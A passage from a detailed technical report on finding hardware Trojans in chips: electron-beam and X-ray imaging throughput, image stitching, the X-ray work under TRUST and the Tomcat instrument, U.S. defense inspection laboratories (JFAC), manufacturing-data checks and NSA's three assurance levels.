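| Metal 5 to 8 | 60–84 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Metal 9 to 14 | 98–160 | 6 | 3.4 |
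| Metal 15 and two "giant" layers | 280–4,000 | 3 | 0.1 |

The total is about 35 days, compared with 167 days if all 18 layers were imaged with 10 nm pixels. The lowest five layers account for 70 percent of the total. The analyst also needs images of the transistors, whose parts are spaced 30 to 50 nm apart in this process. Two more sets of images at those spacings would bring the total to about 47 days.

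Adding coarse layers to a chip therefore adds little beam time, but an analyst still has to remove each one cleanly. Wccftech's *Intel 18A Process Node* lists between 10 and 16 wiring layers on the front of chips made with Intel's newer process and another six on the back. An analyst who wants to reach the transistors from behind, as Puschner and colleagues did, would first have to get through those six.

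### Many beams at once

The biggest gain comes from using more beams. Eberle and colleagues, several of whom worked at Carl Zeiss, described a microscope with 61 beams, spaced 12 micrometers apart. Each beam scans its own small patch and has its own detector, so the microscope records 61 neighboring images at once. Electrons spread over many beams blur one another less than they would in a single strong beam.

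In principle, the 61 detectors could record 1.22 billion pixels a second, enough to cover one layer of the 800 mm² chip at 10 nm in under two hours. Real rates are lower. Eberle and colleagues imaged a silicon test chip at 0.72 billion pixels a second. *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research* (Eberle and Zeidler, 2018) gives an experimental rate of up to a trillion pixels an hour, or 0.28 billion a second. At that rate the layer would take eight hours, 28 times faster than with the single beam in the nine-day calculation.

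Some of the loss comes from overhead. Extra beams shorten the scan, but the microscope still has to move the chip between scans, and these moves take a growing share of the time. The same thing happens in commercial inspection machines. *HMI eScan 1100*, a product page from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, advertises that 25 beams give up to 15 times the throughput of a single-beam tool.

*A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes a machine that imaged part of a graphics processor at 5 nm per pixel in 0.6 seconds. The image contained 1.7 billion pixels but covered only about 0.04 mm². An 800 mm² chip would need almost 19,000 such images per layer. Scanning them would take about three hours, and moving between them would take more than five hours if the machine needed one second to move and settle each time.

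ZEISS advertises a 91-beam model that images a square centimeter in about three hours with 3.5 nm pixels, slightly finer than the 3.75 nm needed for the lowest layer of Intel 4. If the advertised speed holds for a whole chip, an 800 mm² layer would take a day and 18 layers would take 18 days. Coarser pixels on the upper layers might cut the total to about four days, but the actual saving would probably be smaller. Pixel size doesn't change the distance between beams, so the chip would still have to move just as many times.

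These microscopes can resolve features on fairly recent chips. A stitched image in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025), a trade magazine, shows the lowest metal layer of a 10 nm chip, with individual tungsten structures visible in the memory. But the image covers only about 64 by 50 micrometers, and it would take about 250,000 images of that size to cover one layer of an 800 mm² chip.

### Millions of images to join

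A faster microscope also makes data processing a larger part of the work. At one byte per pixel, imaging the lowest layer of the 800 mm² chip at 3.5 nm produces about 65 terabytes, and imaging all 18 layers produces about 240 terabytes, even with coarser pixels for the higher layers.

Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues say in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits* that imaging one square centimeter with 4 nm pixels takes about a million images. One layer of the larger chip would therefore need eight million images. Their software joins images from a ZEISS multi-beam microscope as they come in.

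Images of circuits are hard to stitch together because circuits are so repetitive. Where an overlap contains only parallel wires, the software can shift an image by one wire and still find a seemingly perfect match. Wider overlaps would help, but they mean scanning more of the chip twice. Zhang and colleagues instead make the software pick reference points from all over the overlap, so that one distinctive patch of dirt can't dominate the result. They also boost the contrast until faint polishing marks appear. These marks are a nuisance elsewhere, but they help align the images because, unlike the wires, they don't repeat.

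Because the beams move together, every pair of neighboring images across the boundary should show the same displacement when the microscope shifts from one field to the next. If a few pairs differ from the majority, the software corrects them. If there is no majority, it has the microscope retake the images. Finally, it adjusts the positions of many images together to minimize the total error, giving more weight to pairs with more matching points.

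Recognizing a bad image early matters because the next round of delayering destroys the layer. Deleting images to save space is risky for the same reason. Eberle and Zeidler estimate that storing the outlines of shapes instead of the images can reduce the data by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An inspector could still compare the outlines with the layout, but couldn't check a suspicious outline against the original image or image the layer again.

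### Imaging only part of the chip

The remaining way to save time is to image only part of the chip. Puschner and colleagues imaged just the bottom layer, where the logic cells are, and compared it with the layout. This avoids imaging any of the wiring layers, but it would miss a Trojan made only by rerouting wires.

Reclik and colleagues tried a more selective method on steel. Their microscope makes a quick scan to find possible damage, then rescans only those places at full quality. Software analyzes one part of the sample while the microscope scans the next, so scanning doesn't pause for analysis. They found 95 percent of the damage in 19 percent of the usual time, but finding 99 percent took about 58 percent, roughly three times as long. At those rates, the nine-day layer would take just under two days for 95 percent detection or about five and a half for 99 percent.

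A chip inspection would probably not do as well. Damage in steel is rare and looks different from its surroundings, whereas a substituted logic cell looks much like the thousands of legitimate cells around it. With a reference design, software could compare the quick scan with the layout, and the microscope could rescan every mismatch. That would have helped with the 360 false alarms on Puschner and colleagues' 28 nm chip, since 360 cells can be rechecked quickly, but not with the three cells they missed, because nothing had flagged those for a rescan.

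Chipmakers looking for manufacturing defects can more easily choose where to look, because they know which shapes in a design are hardest to print. PDF Solutions, which analyzes chip production, has a system that uses the design to send the beam straight to those places, according to Semiconductor Engineering. An inspector looking for sabotage can't rely on the same places, because an attacker who knew them would put the Trojan somewhere else.

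Partial imaging works best for an analyst who needs to know about only one part of a chip. If that part covers 10 mm² of the chip's 800 mm², even the single beam from the first calculation could image all 17 layers of it in two days. The analyst must still find the right area first and delayer the chip without ruining it.

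## X-ray imaging of chips from TRUST to laboratory instruments

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle an inspector can image every layer of every chip in a batch without destroying any. DARPA assigned an X-ray team to TRUST's foundry task, and IARPA and the Commerce Department later funded X-ray instruments. The images have become much sharper since then, but the sharpest come from tiny pieces cut out of chips.

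### How X-rays show the wiring

An X-ray picture taken from one direction is a shadow in which all the layers overlap. Tomography separates them by combining pictures from many angles, as a hospital CT scanner does. Each detector reading measures how much one ray weakened on its way through the chip:

*I* = *I*<sub>0</sub> *e*<sup>−(*μ*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *μ*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>

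Here *I*<sub>0</sub> is the intensity without the chip, each *x* is the distance the ray travels through one small block of the chip, and *μ* is how strongly that block absorbs X-rays. A single reading gives only the sum. Rays from other directions pass through the same block but different neighbors, so with enough readings, software can calculate *μ* for every block and show which ones contain metal.

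Copper wiring shows up because copper absorbs more X-rays than the silicon dioxide insulation around it. The difference jumps at 8.98 keV, above which X-rays can knock out copper's innermost electrons. Just above that energy, copper still absorbs only slightly more than the insulation: 80 nm of copper lets through 98.2 percent of the X-rays, and 80 nm of insulation lets through 99.3 percent, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023). A detector has to count a great many photons to measure a difference of about one percent.

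According to Levine and colleagues, the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises as the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so seeing details half the size takes 16 times as many photons. In a laboratory, the X-rays also have to come from a smaller spot, which typically produces at most a quarter as many photons per second, so the scan takes at least 64 times as long.

The field of view also shrinks, because the detector has a fixed number of pixels and each one covers less of the chip. Longer exposures collect more photons but give the beam and the chip more time to drift. Levine and colleagues calculate that the drift should stay below about three-eighths of the smallest feature's width. That allows 60 nm of drift for a 160 nm wire, but less than 6 nm for the 15 nm wires in the lowest layer of Intel 4.

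### The X-ray work for TRUST

ISI worked on the TRUST task with Stanford, Argonne and Xradia, a maker of X-ray microscopes. The University of Southern California first applied for a patent on the approach in November 2007. Its *Verification of integrated circuits against malicious circuit insertions and modifications* proposes checking the metal wiring with X-rays and everything else with electrical tests, because X-rays barely show the polysilicon and implanted regions that form the transistors.

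The inventors argued that this blind spot matters less than it seems. An attacker can't add even one standard logic gate without adding metal wiring, which X-rays would reveal. Extra transistors without new wiring would have to share existing connections, which would probably make the chip fail ordinary tests. For custom chips, they also suggested dividing the design into sections to limit how much circuitry an attacker could hide. If that kept triggers to 32 bits, a tester making a billion attempts per second could try them all in about four seconds.

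The argument is good for added circuitry but weaker for compromises like those Brookings described, which alter existing transistors without adding metal and may not affect any test result.

The inventors also addressed a common belief that X-rays ruin chips by leaving positive charge in them. They reported that chips at 90 nm and below retain much less charge, and that devices from an IBM 90 nm process recovered completely from 2 million rads after two days in an oven. They estimated that a full scan at 50 nm resolution would expose the chip's surface to at most 3 million rads and the sensitive parts underneath to less than half that.

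On those figures, a 90 nm chip could plausibly survive a 50 nm scan. Survival is less certain at the 30 nm resolution the team later reached. If the dose rises with the number of photons, the fourth-power rule makes the dose nearly eight times higher than at 50 nm, which could mean 11 million rads at the transistors. The patent suggests that chips could tolerate much more than 2 million rads, but gives no test results at such levels.

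SSRL's *X-ray Nanotomography Imaging for Circuit Integrity* (2011) describes how ISI and Xradia imaged a 90 nm chip in three dimensions and displayed its layers one by one. SSRL is Stanford's synchrotron, a large ring-shaped machine that produces intense X-rays by bending the path of very fast electrons. The microscope the team used there was based on an Xradia laboratory model. They could also distinguish structures made of different metals by tuning the X-rays to energies just above and below the point where a particular metal starts absorbing more strongly.

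The microscope's field of view was only 30 micrometers wide. Covering a square centimeter would take more than 110,000 images at each angle, even without overlaps, so the team put much of its work into software to align and join them. SSRL says the method "could be used" to look for modifications, but doesn't report a scan time or whether the team found any planted changes.

SSRL credits a DARPA program called EXPOSE ("Enhancing trust with X-ray Phase-Optimized Scanning Equipment"). This was very probably the TRUST X-ray task under another name, since the participants match and the contract number dates from fiscal 2007. USC ISI calls EXPOSE the first project of its kind. The institute later set up SURE, a center for secure and robust electronics. USC Viterbi's *Disruptive Electronics* presents the X-ray method as one of the center's main tools. In that article, Michael Bajura, who led the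 work, said that treating chip inspection as a medical imaging problem had been "a great opportunity".

### Sharper pictures from Switzerland

Another USC group, led by electrical engineer Anthony Levi, worked on the problem with the Paul Scherrer Institute, which runs the Swiss Light Source synchrotron. None of the USC researchers on the group's 2020 paper had worked on the 2011 one. The 2020 paper includes a notice giving the US government the right to reprint it, which suggests American funding, but the paper doesn't name an agency.

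This group avoided the Stanford microscope's main weakness, that X-ray lenses can't focus finely enough, by using ptychography, which doesn't use a lens to form the image. A laser-like X-ray beam illuminates one small spot on the chip after another, and a detector several meters away records the pattern of bright and dark patches made by the scattered X-rays. The spots overlap, so each part of the chip contributes to several patterns. Software then searches for the one structure that would produce all of them.

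Levi and Aeppli (2022) write in *The Naked Chip* that the team bought an Intel Pentium processor for about $50, removed the packaging and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometers wide. They rotated it in a beam 2 micrometers across. The resulting 2017 paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reports a resolution of 14.6 nm.

The team used laminography to image a flat chip without cutting out a cylinder. They tilted the chip and rotated it in the beam, because X-rays can cross a chip at a slant but can't get through it edge-on. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) describes tests on a 16 nm chip. The researchers traced the wires in the lowest metal layer correctly, then put a false wiring pattern in the design file, and their software found the mismatch. This was an easy test because they changed the file rather than the chip and planted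 only a few errors in one small region. It is still a rare public example of X-ray inspection against a reference design.

*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) explains that imaging at a slant always misses some depth information, which makes the boundaries between layers ambiguous. A detailed reconstruction of the same kind of chip used 2,000 separate scans, each with 200 beam positions.

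In 2024 the Swiss researchers, with Levi among their co-authors, reached a resolution of 4 nm. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains that they had been stuck near 15 nm for years because the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure. A faster detector let them take many short exposures at each point, and software added together those taken with the beam in the same place to produce a sharp, bright image. The sample was less than 5 micrometers across.

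### Tomcat: an X-ray source attached to the chip

Levine and colleagues, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Sandia, wanted an instrument that would fit in an ordinary laboratory. IARPA funded part of the work, and BAE Systems, one of the TRUST contractors, helped develop the concept. The review *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024) traces the instrument's name from NSENSE to Tomcat (Tomographic Circuit Analysis Tool) to MINT.

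*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tomcat uses the beam of a scanning electron microscope to make X-rays. The beam, about 80 nm wide, strikes a 100 nm thick platinum film on the back of the chip, and the film emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nm across. The X-rays pass through a spacer, 8.5 micrometers of silicon left from the original wafer, and then through the circuit, spreading out until they reach a set of detectors 75 mm away. The team chose platinum partly because its strongest useful emission, at 9.4 keV, is just above the energy at which copper's absorption jumps.

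The thin spacer is what makes the instrument compact. The magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to circuit:

75 mm / 10.3 μm ≈ 7,300

The shadow of a 160 nm wire is therefore about 1.2 mm wide, roughly twice the spacing between detectors. If the silicon were 300 micrometers thick, the magnification would be only about 250 and the shadow 0.04 mm wide, far too small for these detectors to resolve.

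The detectors are superconductors, cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero and kept on the verge of losing their superconductivity. A single X-ray photon warms one slightly, which sharply raises its resistance, and the size of the change gives the photon's energy. The team wanted to measure energy because some electrons pass through the platinum and produce stray X-rays from a much wider area deeper in the sample. Selecting photons with platinum's characteristic energy let the researchers discard the strays. Even accepting all photons from 9.1 to 10.1 keV gave essentially the same picture, and simulations indicated that 87 percent of those photons came from the platinum film.

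The test chip was from the 130 nm node, with wires as narrow as 160 nm. In the most detailed scans, the beam stopped for 45 seconds at points about 400 nm apart. The team repeated this at 12 angles, from −37.5 to 45 degrees. The refrigerator could keep the detectors cold for only about 18 hours at a time, so the researchers collected one angle a day. They had to repeat some scans that had drifted too far, and the data took 20 days to collect. The finished image covered 100 square micrometers.

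### Reconstructing the circuit

The software divided the region into 7.5 million blocks, each 40 × 40 × 80 nm. The detectors had supplied only 2.6 million readings, or about one for every three blocks. The readings were also noisy. Each contained 244 photons on average, and that count varies by about 6 percent by chance, while replacing one block of insulation with copper changes it by only about 1 percent.

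Levine and colleagues tried two ways of reconstructing an image from these readings. The first, maximum likelihood-expectation maximization, starts with a guessed image. It repeatedly calculates the readings that image would have produced and adjusts the image to make the real readings more probable. This method was less sensitive to mistaken assumptions, such as the wrong beam strength, which made it very useful early in the project.

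The second method, a NIST program called TomoScatt, also factors in how plausible the image is, favoring uniform areas with sharp edges because chips are built that way. It can model the X-ray source as 200 separate points instead of one to account for the source's width. TomoScatt gave better contrast and finer detail.

The team compared the results with the chip's design file, which it had not used in the reconstruction, and the wires matched. The image also contained rows of metal squares that were not in the file. The foundry had added these squares as fill, which TRUST's inspectors also had to exclude.

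The vias that touch the transistors were harder to image. They were faint until the researchers included lower-energy X-rays, which suggests that they are tungsten or tantalum, not copper. TomoScatt also merged some neighboring vias because it favors uniform areas over closely spaced dots. An inspector could mistake these merged vias for a short circuit, or dismiss a real short circuit as a reconstruction error. Levine and colleagues found the image consistent with the design but did not measure the probability of detection or false alarm, so Tomcat's results can't be compared with TRUST's targets.

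The instrument has since become much faster. *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) reported an upgrade from 240 superconducting detectors to about 1,000, of which 818 worked, with 3,000 planned. The largest gain came from replacing the superconducting detectors with a commercial X-ray camera that has more than four million pixels. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) rescanned the same sample with this camera. They collected 40 times as many photons in just over 10 hours as the original scan did in at least 210 hours of detector time, and found that less than two hours of data would have been enough. They measured a resolution of 75 to 80 nm. The Commerce Department's CHIPS Metrology Program paid for the work.

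The superconducting detectors may still be useful for smaller circuits. A smaller X-ray spot requires a thinner film, which stops fewer electrons, so more of the X-rays come from elsewhere in the sample. Nakamura and colleagues expect that below about 100 nm, an instrument will need to sort photons by energy again.

### How non-destructive is it?

In a 2009 talk, Xradia's founder called X-ray imaging nondestructive and said it needed minimal or no sample preparation (Yun (2009), in *X-Ray Microscopy for Interconnect Characterization*). That is reasonable for finding a cracked solder joint inside a package, but the samples used for the detailed images of chip wiring needed much more preparation.

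For Tomcat, the researchers removed the chip's upper wiring layers with an ion beam, leaving three layers of wires and three of vias. This permanently disabled the chip, because the removed layers brought in its power and signals. The researchers then glued the remainder to a sheet of carbon, ground the silicon down to 8.5 micrometers, and coated it with chromium and platinum. Removing the upper layers was optional and mainly saved time, but the instrument can't work without the thinning.

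The sample survives X-ray imaging, so Fonseca and colleagues could scan it again years later with a different detector. Delayering would have made that impossible, and an ion beam that cuts away material between electron microscope pictures also destroys the region it images. A second laboratory can reuse the sample to check a suspicious result, but the military can't install the chip afterward.

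Levi and Aeppli write that laminography can reveal the wiring of entire chips "without damaging them", but also that their X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometers. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) gives the beam's angle as 61 degrees from the perpendicular, so each ray travels through about twice the chip's thickness. If the penetration depth is the distance over which the intensity falls to 37 percent, a chip 300 micrometers thick would let through about one photon in a billion, so researchers have to thin the chip first. In November 2026, *BeST* (2026) described a scan of a 40 nm microcontroller at a German synchrotron for which the researchers still had to expose the silicon and thin it from the back.

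A thinned chip can still work, and the optical methods in CAT and IRIS depended on this. Laminography might therefore leave a chip working, provided the X-rays don't ruin it. Holler and colleagues acknowledge that high doses can deform a sample slightly and propose correcting the image in software, which would not repair the chip. They don't report running a chip after a scan.

### Laboratories and synchrotrons

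The best published resolution for a chip is still the 4 nm from 2024, which Fonseca and colleagues cited as the synchrotron record in February 2026. Their own laboratory X-ray instrument reached 75 to 80 nm, about the best for that type of instrument imaging a chip. They put the resolution of most commercial machines at 300 nm to 1 micrometer, and that of a rival design based on an electron microscope at 100 to 150 nm, though the rival design requires more destructive sample preparation. Levine and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic about commercial machines and thought some might reach several tens of nanometers in very small samples.

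Resolution is only part of the comparison because the areas imaged are so small. The last column of this table assumes that each instrument could maintain its reported speed over a full square millimeter.

| Scan | Resolution | Area and time | Time for 1 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss synchrotron, overview | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 2 weeks |
| Swiss synchrotron, close-up | 19 nm | 40 μm circle in 60 hours | 5.4 years |
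| Tomcat, original detectors | 160 nm features | 100 μm² in 20 days | 550 years |
| Tomcat, X-ray camera | 75–80 nm | about 250 μm² in 10 hours | 4.6 years |

With two hours of data per region, the last figure would fall to about 11 months. By comparison, ZEISS advertises a 91-beam electron microscope that images a square centimeter of one layer in about three hours. For now, X-ray imaging suits an analyst who already knows which small area to examine.

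Holler and colleagues expect better synchrotron sources and optics to deliver 10,000 times as many usable X-rays, enough for 2 nm resolution in the time that 19 nm took. This agrees with the fourth-power rule, since (19/2)<sup>4</sup> is about 8,100. But depth of field shrinks with the square of the resolution, as *Extended depth-of-field X-ray tomography at 4 nm resolution* (2024) notes, so at 4 nm it is about 23 times shallower than at 19 nm. Images of thicker samples then need new scanning and reconstruction methods to stay sharp throughout.

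Levine and colleagues concede that synchrotrons will probably stay ahead in speed and resolution. But they argue that synchrotrons will always be scarce, and that governments and companies can meet their security requirements more easily with a laboratory instrument in-house. An American agency, for example, would have good reason not to send a secret chip to a synchrotron in Switzerland. According to Fonseca and colleagues, chipmakers also want answers about a failure within about a day, which is difficult if they have to book time at a shared facility.

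Fonseca and colleagues expect a better electron microscope to double their resolution, to roughly 40 nm. Going much further will be difficult because X-rays spread out as they pass small objects. By Levine and colleagues' criterion, the smallest feature that casts a clean shadow is about √(*λz*), where *λ* is the wavelength and *z* is the distance from source to circuit. For Tomcat this is 35 nm. To cast clean shadows of Intel 4's 15 nm wires, the source would have to be within 1.8 micrometers of them, but the six layers in Tomcat's sample are 3.3 micrometers thick. An instrument for current chips would therefore need software that can reconstruct wires from blurred shadows.

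## The defense laboratories that inherited the work

DARPA and IARPA fund a research program for only a few years. For the military to use the results routinely, a permanent organization has to maintain the equipment, train people to run it and accept chips for inspection. The Defense Department gave that job to the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC). JFAC is a federation of defense organizations that check hardware and software for the offices that manage weapons and other military systems.

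### Two laws and a memo

Nowotny (2023), in *Joint Federated Assurance Center*, traces JFAC to section 933 of the fiscal 2013 defense authorization act, section 937 of the fiscal 2014 act, and a 2015 policy memo from the deputy secretary of defense. The first covered software assurance. The fiscal 2014 act called for "a joint federation of capabilities" to secure both the hardware and the software that the Defense Department uses.

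JFAC formed its steering committee in July 2014 and declared itself ready for initial operation on 10 April 2016 (Hurt, 2016, *DoD Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) Update*). That August it signed an agreement with the Energy Department to share policies, plans and findings that would help protect nuclear weapons from supply-chain tampering. Much of JFAC's early work focused on software, and $1.17 million went to shared licenses for code-checking tools.

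For chips, Hurt listed three kinds of verification. Physical verification means taking a chip or circuit board apart. Functional verification means screening selected chips without destroying them. Design verification covers the design files, such as netlists, purchased blocks and the bitstreams that configure FPGAs. A laboratory limited to physical verification can confirm that a chip matches its layout, but it can't find a Trojan that was already in the layout.

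NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide to securing FPGAs, credits four JFAC laboratories: NSA's own, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Navy's Crane laboratory and the Army's Aviation and Missile Center.

Crane has the broadest role. It received IRIS's scanning optical microscope in 2014. By 2017 it was also managing the department's chip strategy day to day, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget request *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017). The Air Force laboratory has sponsored the most detailed public work on recovering a design from a finished chip. NSA publishes most of the guidance and has a hardware reverse engineering office, whose chief briefed a 2023 review panel on the department's FPGA strategy.

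The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) works on supply and accredits the companies in the trusted supplier program. In 2017 it was also arranging for a commercial mask maker to open a Secret-level production line for chips down to 14 nm, so that a weapons program could use an ordinary foundry and still control its masks.

### The fiscal 2018 request

In May 2017 the department asked for $83.6 million, all of it from the old Trusted Foundry budget, for one part of its Trusted and Assured Microelectronics program. The department wanted to end its dependence on a single trusted supplier of leading-edge chips, which about 30 percent of its major weapons programs were using.

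About half of the request, $41.5 million, was for verification and standards. The department planned to spend a similar amount every year through fiscal 2022, or about $202 million in all. Each year's budget would be nearly as large as all the announced TRUST contracts for USC and Raytheon combined, although it also had to cover training and work with industry on standards. The other half of the request would pay for research into new ways of making and protecting chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense made a companion request for $61.1 million, mainly for secure design environments and FPGA work.

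The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that the laboratories had trouble with chips below 45 nm, took too long to complete their analyses, and needed better ways to examine purchased blocks of circuitry and FPGAs. TRUST had worked on speed, purchased blocks and FPGAs a decade earlier. Either its methods weren't good enough or the laboratories weren't routinely using them.

The 45 nm limit is also surprising, because 22 nm chips had been in production for about five years and Sandia had been chosen in 2015 to receive CAT's tools for them. One likely explanation is that a research group can spend weeks getting one good image from a small piece of a 22 nm chip, while a service has to process whole parts for customers with deadlines.

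The department wanted at least two laboratories that could do physical, functional and design verification, which suggests that at most one could do all three in 2017. The goal applied only to "state-of-the practice" parts, meaning those in common use, so the laboratories could have met it without being able to handle the newest chips. The department also said it would look for a higher probability of detection and lower cost and time per part, but it set no numbers for these, whereas TRUST had set a pass mark for every phase.

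Six years later, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presented the findings of a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. The panel found that the national security community lacked the tools, techniques and workforce to fully meet the needs of state-of-the-art chips. It also found that JFAC was short of resources and that many weapons programs didn't know what its hardware laboratories could do.

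The laboratories could have made progress after 2017, such as learning to handle 32 or 22 nm parts, and still fallen short, because the panel concentrated on chips at roughly 12 nm and below. The details are hard to judge from outside because Sandia's briefing to the panel on these gaps was classified. The panel's finding is three years old, and the laboratories may have caught up somewhat since.

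### Taking apart one module

The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for a workflow that turns a finished chip back into design files. Engineers at Battelle, a nonprofit research institute in Ohio, did most of the published work.

Kimura, Scholl and colleagues delayered and imaged a commercial 130 nm microcontroller for *A Decomposition Workflow for Integrated Circuit Verification and Validation* (2020). They used a program called Pix2Net to extract the shapes on each layer. From these shapes they rebuilt the layout and netlist of two parts of the chip, a read-only memory and a circuit for serial communication.

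They tested error detection separately, on a circuit that does arithmetic with decimal fractions. They put several types of error into its layout, extracted a netlist from each altered version and used formal verification to compare the logic with what the designer intended. This exposed the errors. But because the errors went into a layout file, the experiment seems to have tested only the steps after imaging. A real chip would first have to be polished and imaged, and those steps introduce defects that could hide the errors.

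Waite, Schaffranek and colleagues (2020), in *From Silicon to Simulation*, took a manufactured circuit through the whole process. The circuit was a 130 nm serial peripheral interface, a small module that chips use to exchange data one bit at a time. They compared the recovered layout with the original and found extra cells, which the foundry had added as fill. They then showed that the recovered netlist was logically equivalent to the original and that it passed every check in the designer's own simulations. They concluded that the module could be trusted.

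Comparing both the layout and the netlist addresses much of Tatum's criticism of TRUST, because the layout shows altered wires that don't appear in a netlist. Neither comparison might detect a change to the implanted regions.

The result is also better evidence about false alarms than about detecting Trojans. To get an equivalent netlist, Waite and colleagues had to recover the module without any error that affected its logic, which is hard to do. But the module contained no Trojans, so a method that missed every Trojan would also have passed it.

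A year later the group moved to a 45 nm version of the same kind of module. *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node Serial Peripheral Interface Module* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes how they exposed its 24 layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vias, two of polysilicon and one of active silicon. The smallest features were 40 nm wide, and the polishing and liquid etching that had worked at 130 nm were no longer precise enough on their own. For the thinnest layers, the engineers glued the chip face down, etched away the silicon from behind and finished with a beam of xenon ions. The active silicon was only 80 nm thick, so polishing could easily have gone through it.

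The region they exposed measured about 500 by 100 micrometers, or 0.05 mm². With 10 nm pixels and two microseconds on each, imaging one layer would take 17 minutes, and all 24 would take less than seven hours. At the same rate, imaging all 24 layers of a whole 800 mm² chip would take about 12 years.

The workflow therefore suits a program office worried about one part of a chip, such as the module that handles encryption keys. It also shows why the department's 2017 request listed 45 nm as a limit, since preparing one small module at that size was still a research topic four years later.

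### Checking the factory's records

Inspectors can also look for signs of tampering in a chip's manufacturing records. Chipmakers constantly measure production because small variations ruin chips. The Defense Department's policy of quantifiable assurance would have them share some of these data with the government.

Coleman gives several examples of what the data might show. If a batch of wafers sat somewhere longer than expected, somebody may have had time to tamper with it. The process records should also show whether the factory treated the military's batch differently from others, and production counts can reveal whether it made extra copies of a chip without permission.

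Unlike tearing down a sample, checking records covers the whole batch and destroys no chips. If someone put a Trojan into only a few chips, data on every wafer might reveal when it happened.

The department tested the idea in a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes, led by Microsoft. BAE Systems and Raytheon designed three chips, including a microprocessor for space. Intel and GlobalFoundries manufactured them, finishing in May 2023. The companies delivered the data the government had asked for, nearly all of which they already collected. Reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

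The pilot also showed how much work remains. Companies sent their data in different formats, and people had to compile much of it by hand. Some software vendors require a confidentiality agreement before anyone may see their tools' output. Reviewers mostly looked at each type of data separately, although comparing the different types may provide the most useful clues. The evaluation of the manufacturing data was still under way when the panel reported.

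The panel also rejected the word "quantifiable". It found that nobody can measure assurance, only evaluate it from evidence and analysis. DARPA, by contrast, had hoped TRUST would give buyers a number for how far they could trust a part. The two positions can be reconciled. TRUST could measure how often a method found changes that a red team had planted, because the scorers knew the answers. But a buyer also needs to know how likely it is that a real adversary has altered a particular chip, and testing planted changes can't establish that.

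A more basic weakness of factory data is that the government would be relying on information from the companies it is trying to check. An attacker who controls the factory's computers might alter the records as well as the chip, and a foreign foundry could refuse to share its records. The method also doesn't yet cover commercial off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of what the military buys.

### NSA's three levels

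Checking every chip as thoroughly as one in a nuclear weapon would cost too much, so NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs. At higher levels, failure or sabotage would do more harm, and the program has to defend against more expensive attacks.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the system fails | Essential military capabilities remain | Grave, but backups can take over | Extremely grave, possibly a threat to the government's existence |
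| Access the attacker needs | One easy way in, such as one American without a clearance | One difficult way in, such as one American with a clearance | Several difficult ways in |
| Technology | Already public | Shown to be practical | Feasible, but may not exist yet |
| Effort | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national priority |
| Effect of the attack | Disables or takes over a system on command | May only create a weakness for later use, or reach only some systems | May only degrade performance, or be hard to control |

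Each level includes the threats from the levels below it. The attacks in the first column are the most likely because they are cheap and very useful. Those in the last column are expensive, less useful or both, so only the most critical systems have to defend against them.

A program first sets a level for the whole system and then considers each component. If an aircraft is at Level 3, a chip whose failure would end the mission stays at Level 3, while one whose failure would cause an acceptable loss of performance can drop to Level 2. NSA warns against judging a component only by how important its own job seems. A simple chip that distributes power may handle no secrets, but an attacker who controls it could shut down the whole system. A chip that shares an unfiltered connection with a more critical chip must meet the more critical chip's level.

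These definitions affect what an inspection has to find. A Trojan that reaches only some of the chips, when the attacker can't choose which, first appears at Level 2. Tearing down a small sample is least reliable in this case. Tampering that makes chips wear out sooner, without a trigger, belongs at Level 3 because the attacker can't control when they fail.

To apply the person-year limits, someone has to estimate how much effort an attack would take. Raising the estimate from five person-years to seven would move the same attack out of Level 1, and a Level 1 program would no longer have to defend against it. Attacks also get easier as technology spreads, so a program that relies on an old estimate could leave out attacks it should defend against.

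NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the agency's list of its reports, shows how long it has taken to turn the levels into instructions. NSA published practices for FPGAs at Levels 2 and 3 in 2023 and updated those for Level 1 in 2024. It didn't publish any for ASICs until 25 August 2026, when it released a catalog of threats and a guide to Level 1. (The titles now refer to the "DoW", because the Defense Department has begun calling itself the Department of War.)

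*NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the catalog sorts the ways an adversary could compromise an ASIC into 18 categories and suggests defenses. The categories cover much more than the foundry, including the design requirements, a company's computer systems, design software and purchased blocks. The guides to Levels 2 and 3 are still to come, so advice on ASICs is least specific for the systems that most need protection.

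In 2022 NSA also expected to publish three guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts, but none is on the agency's list. This may be because such parts are harder to write rules for, since the buyer has no say in how the maker designs them and usually can't see the design.

### The case against relying on a trusted foundry

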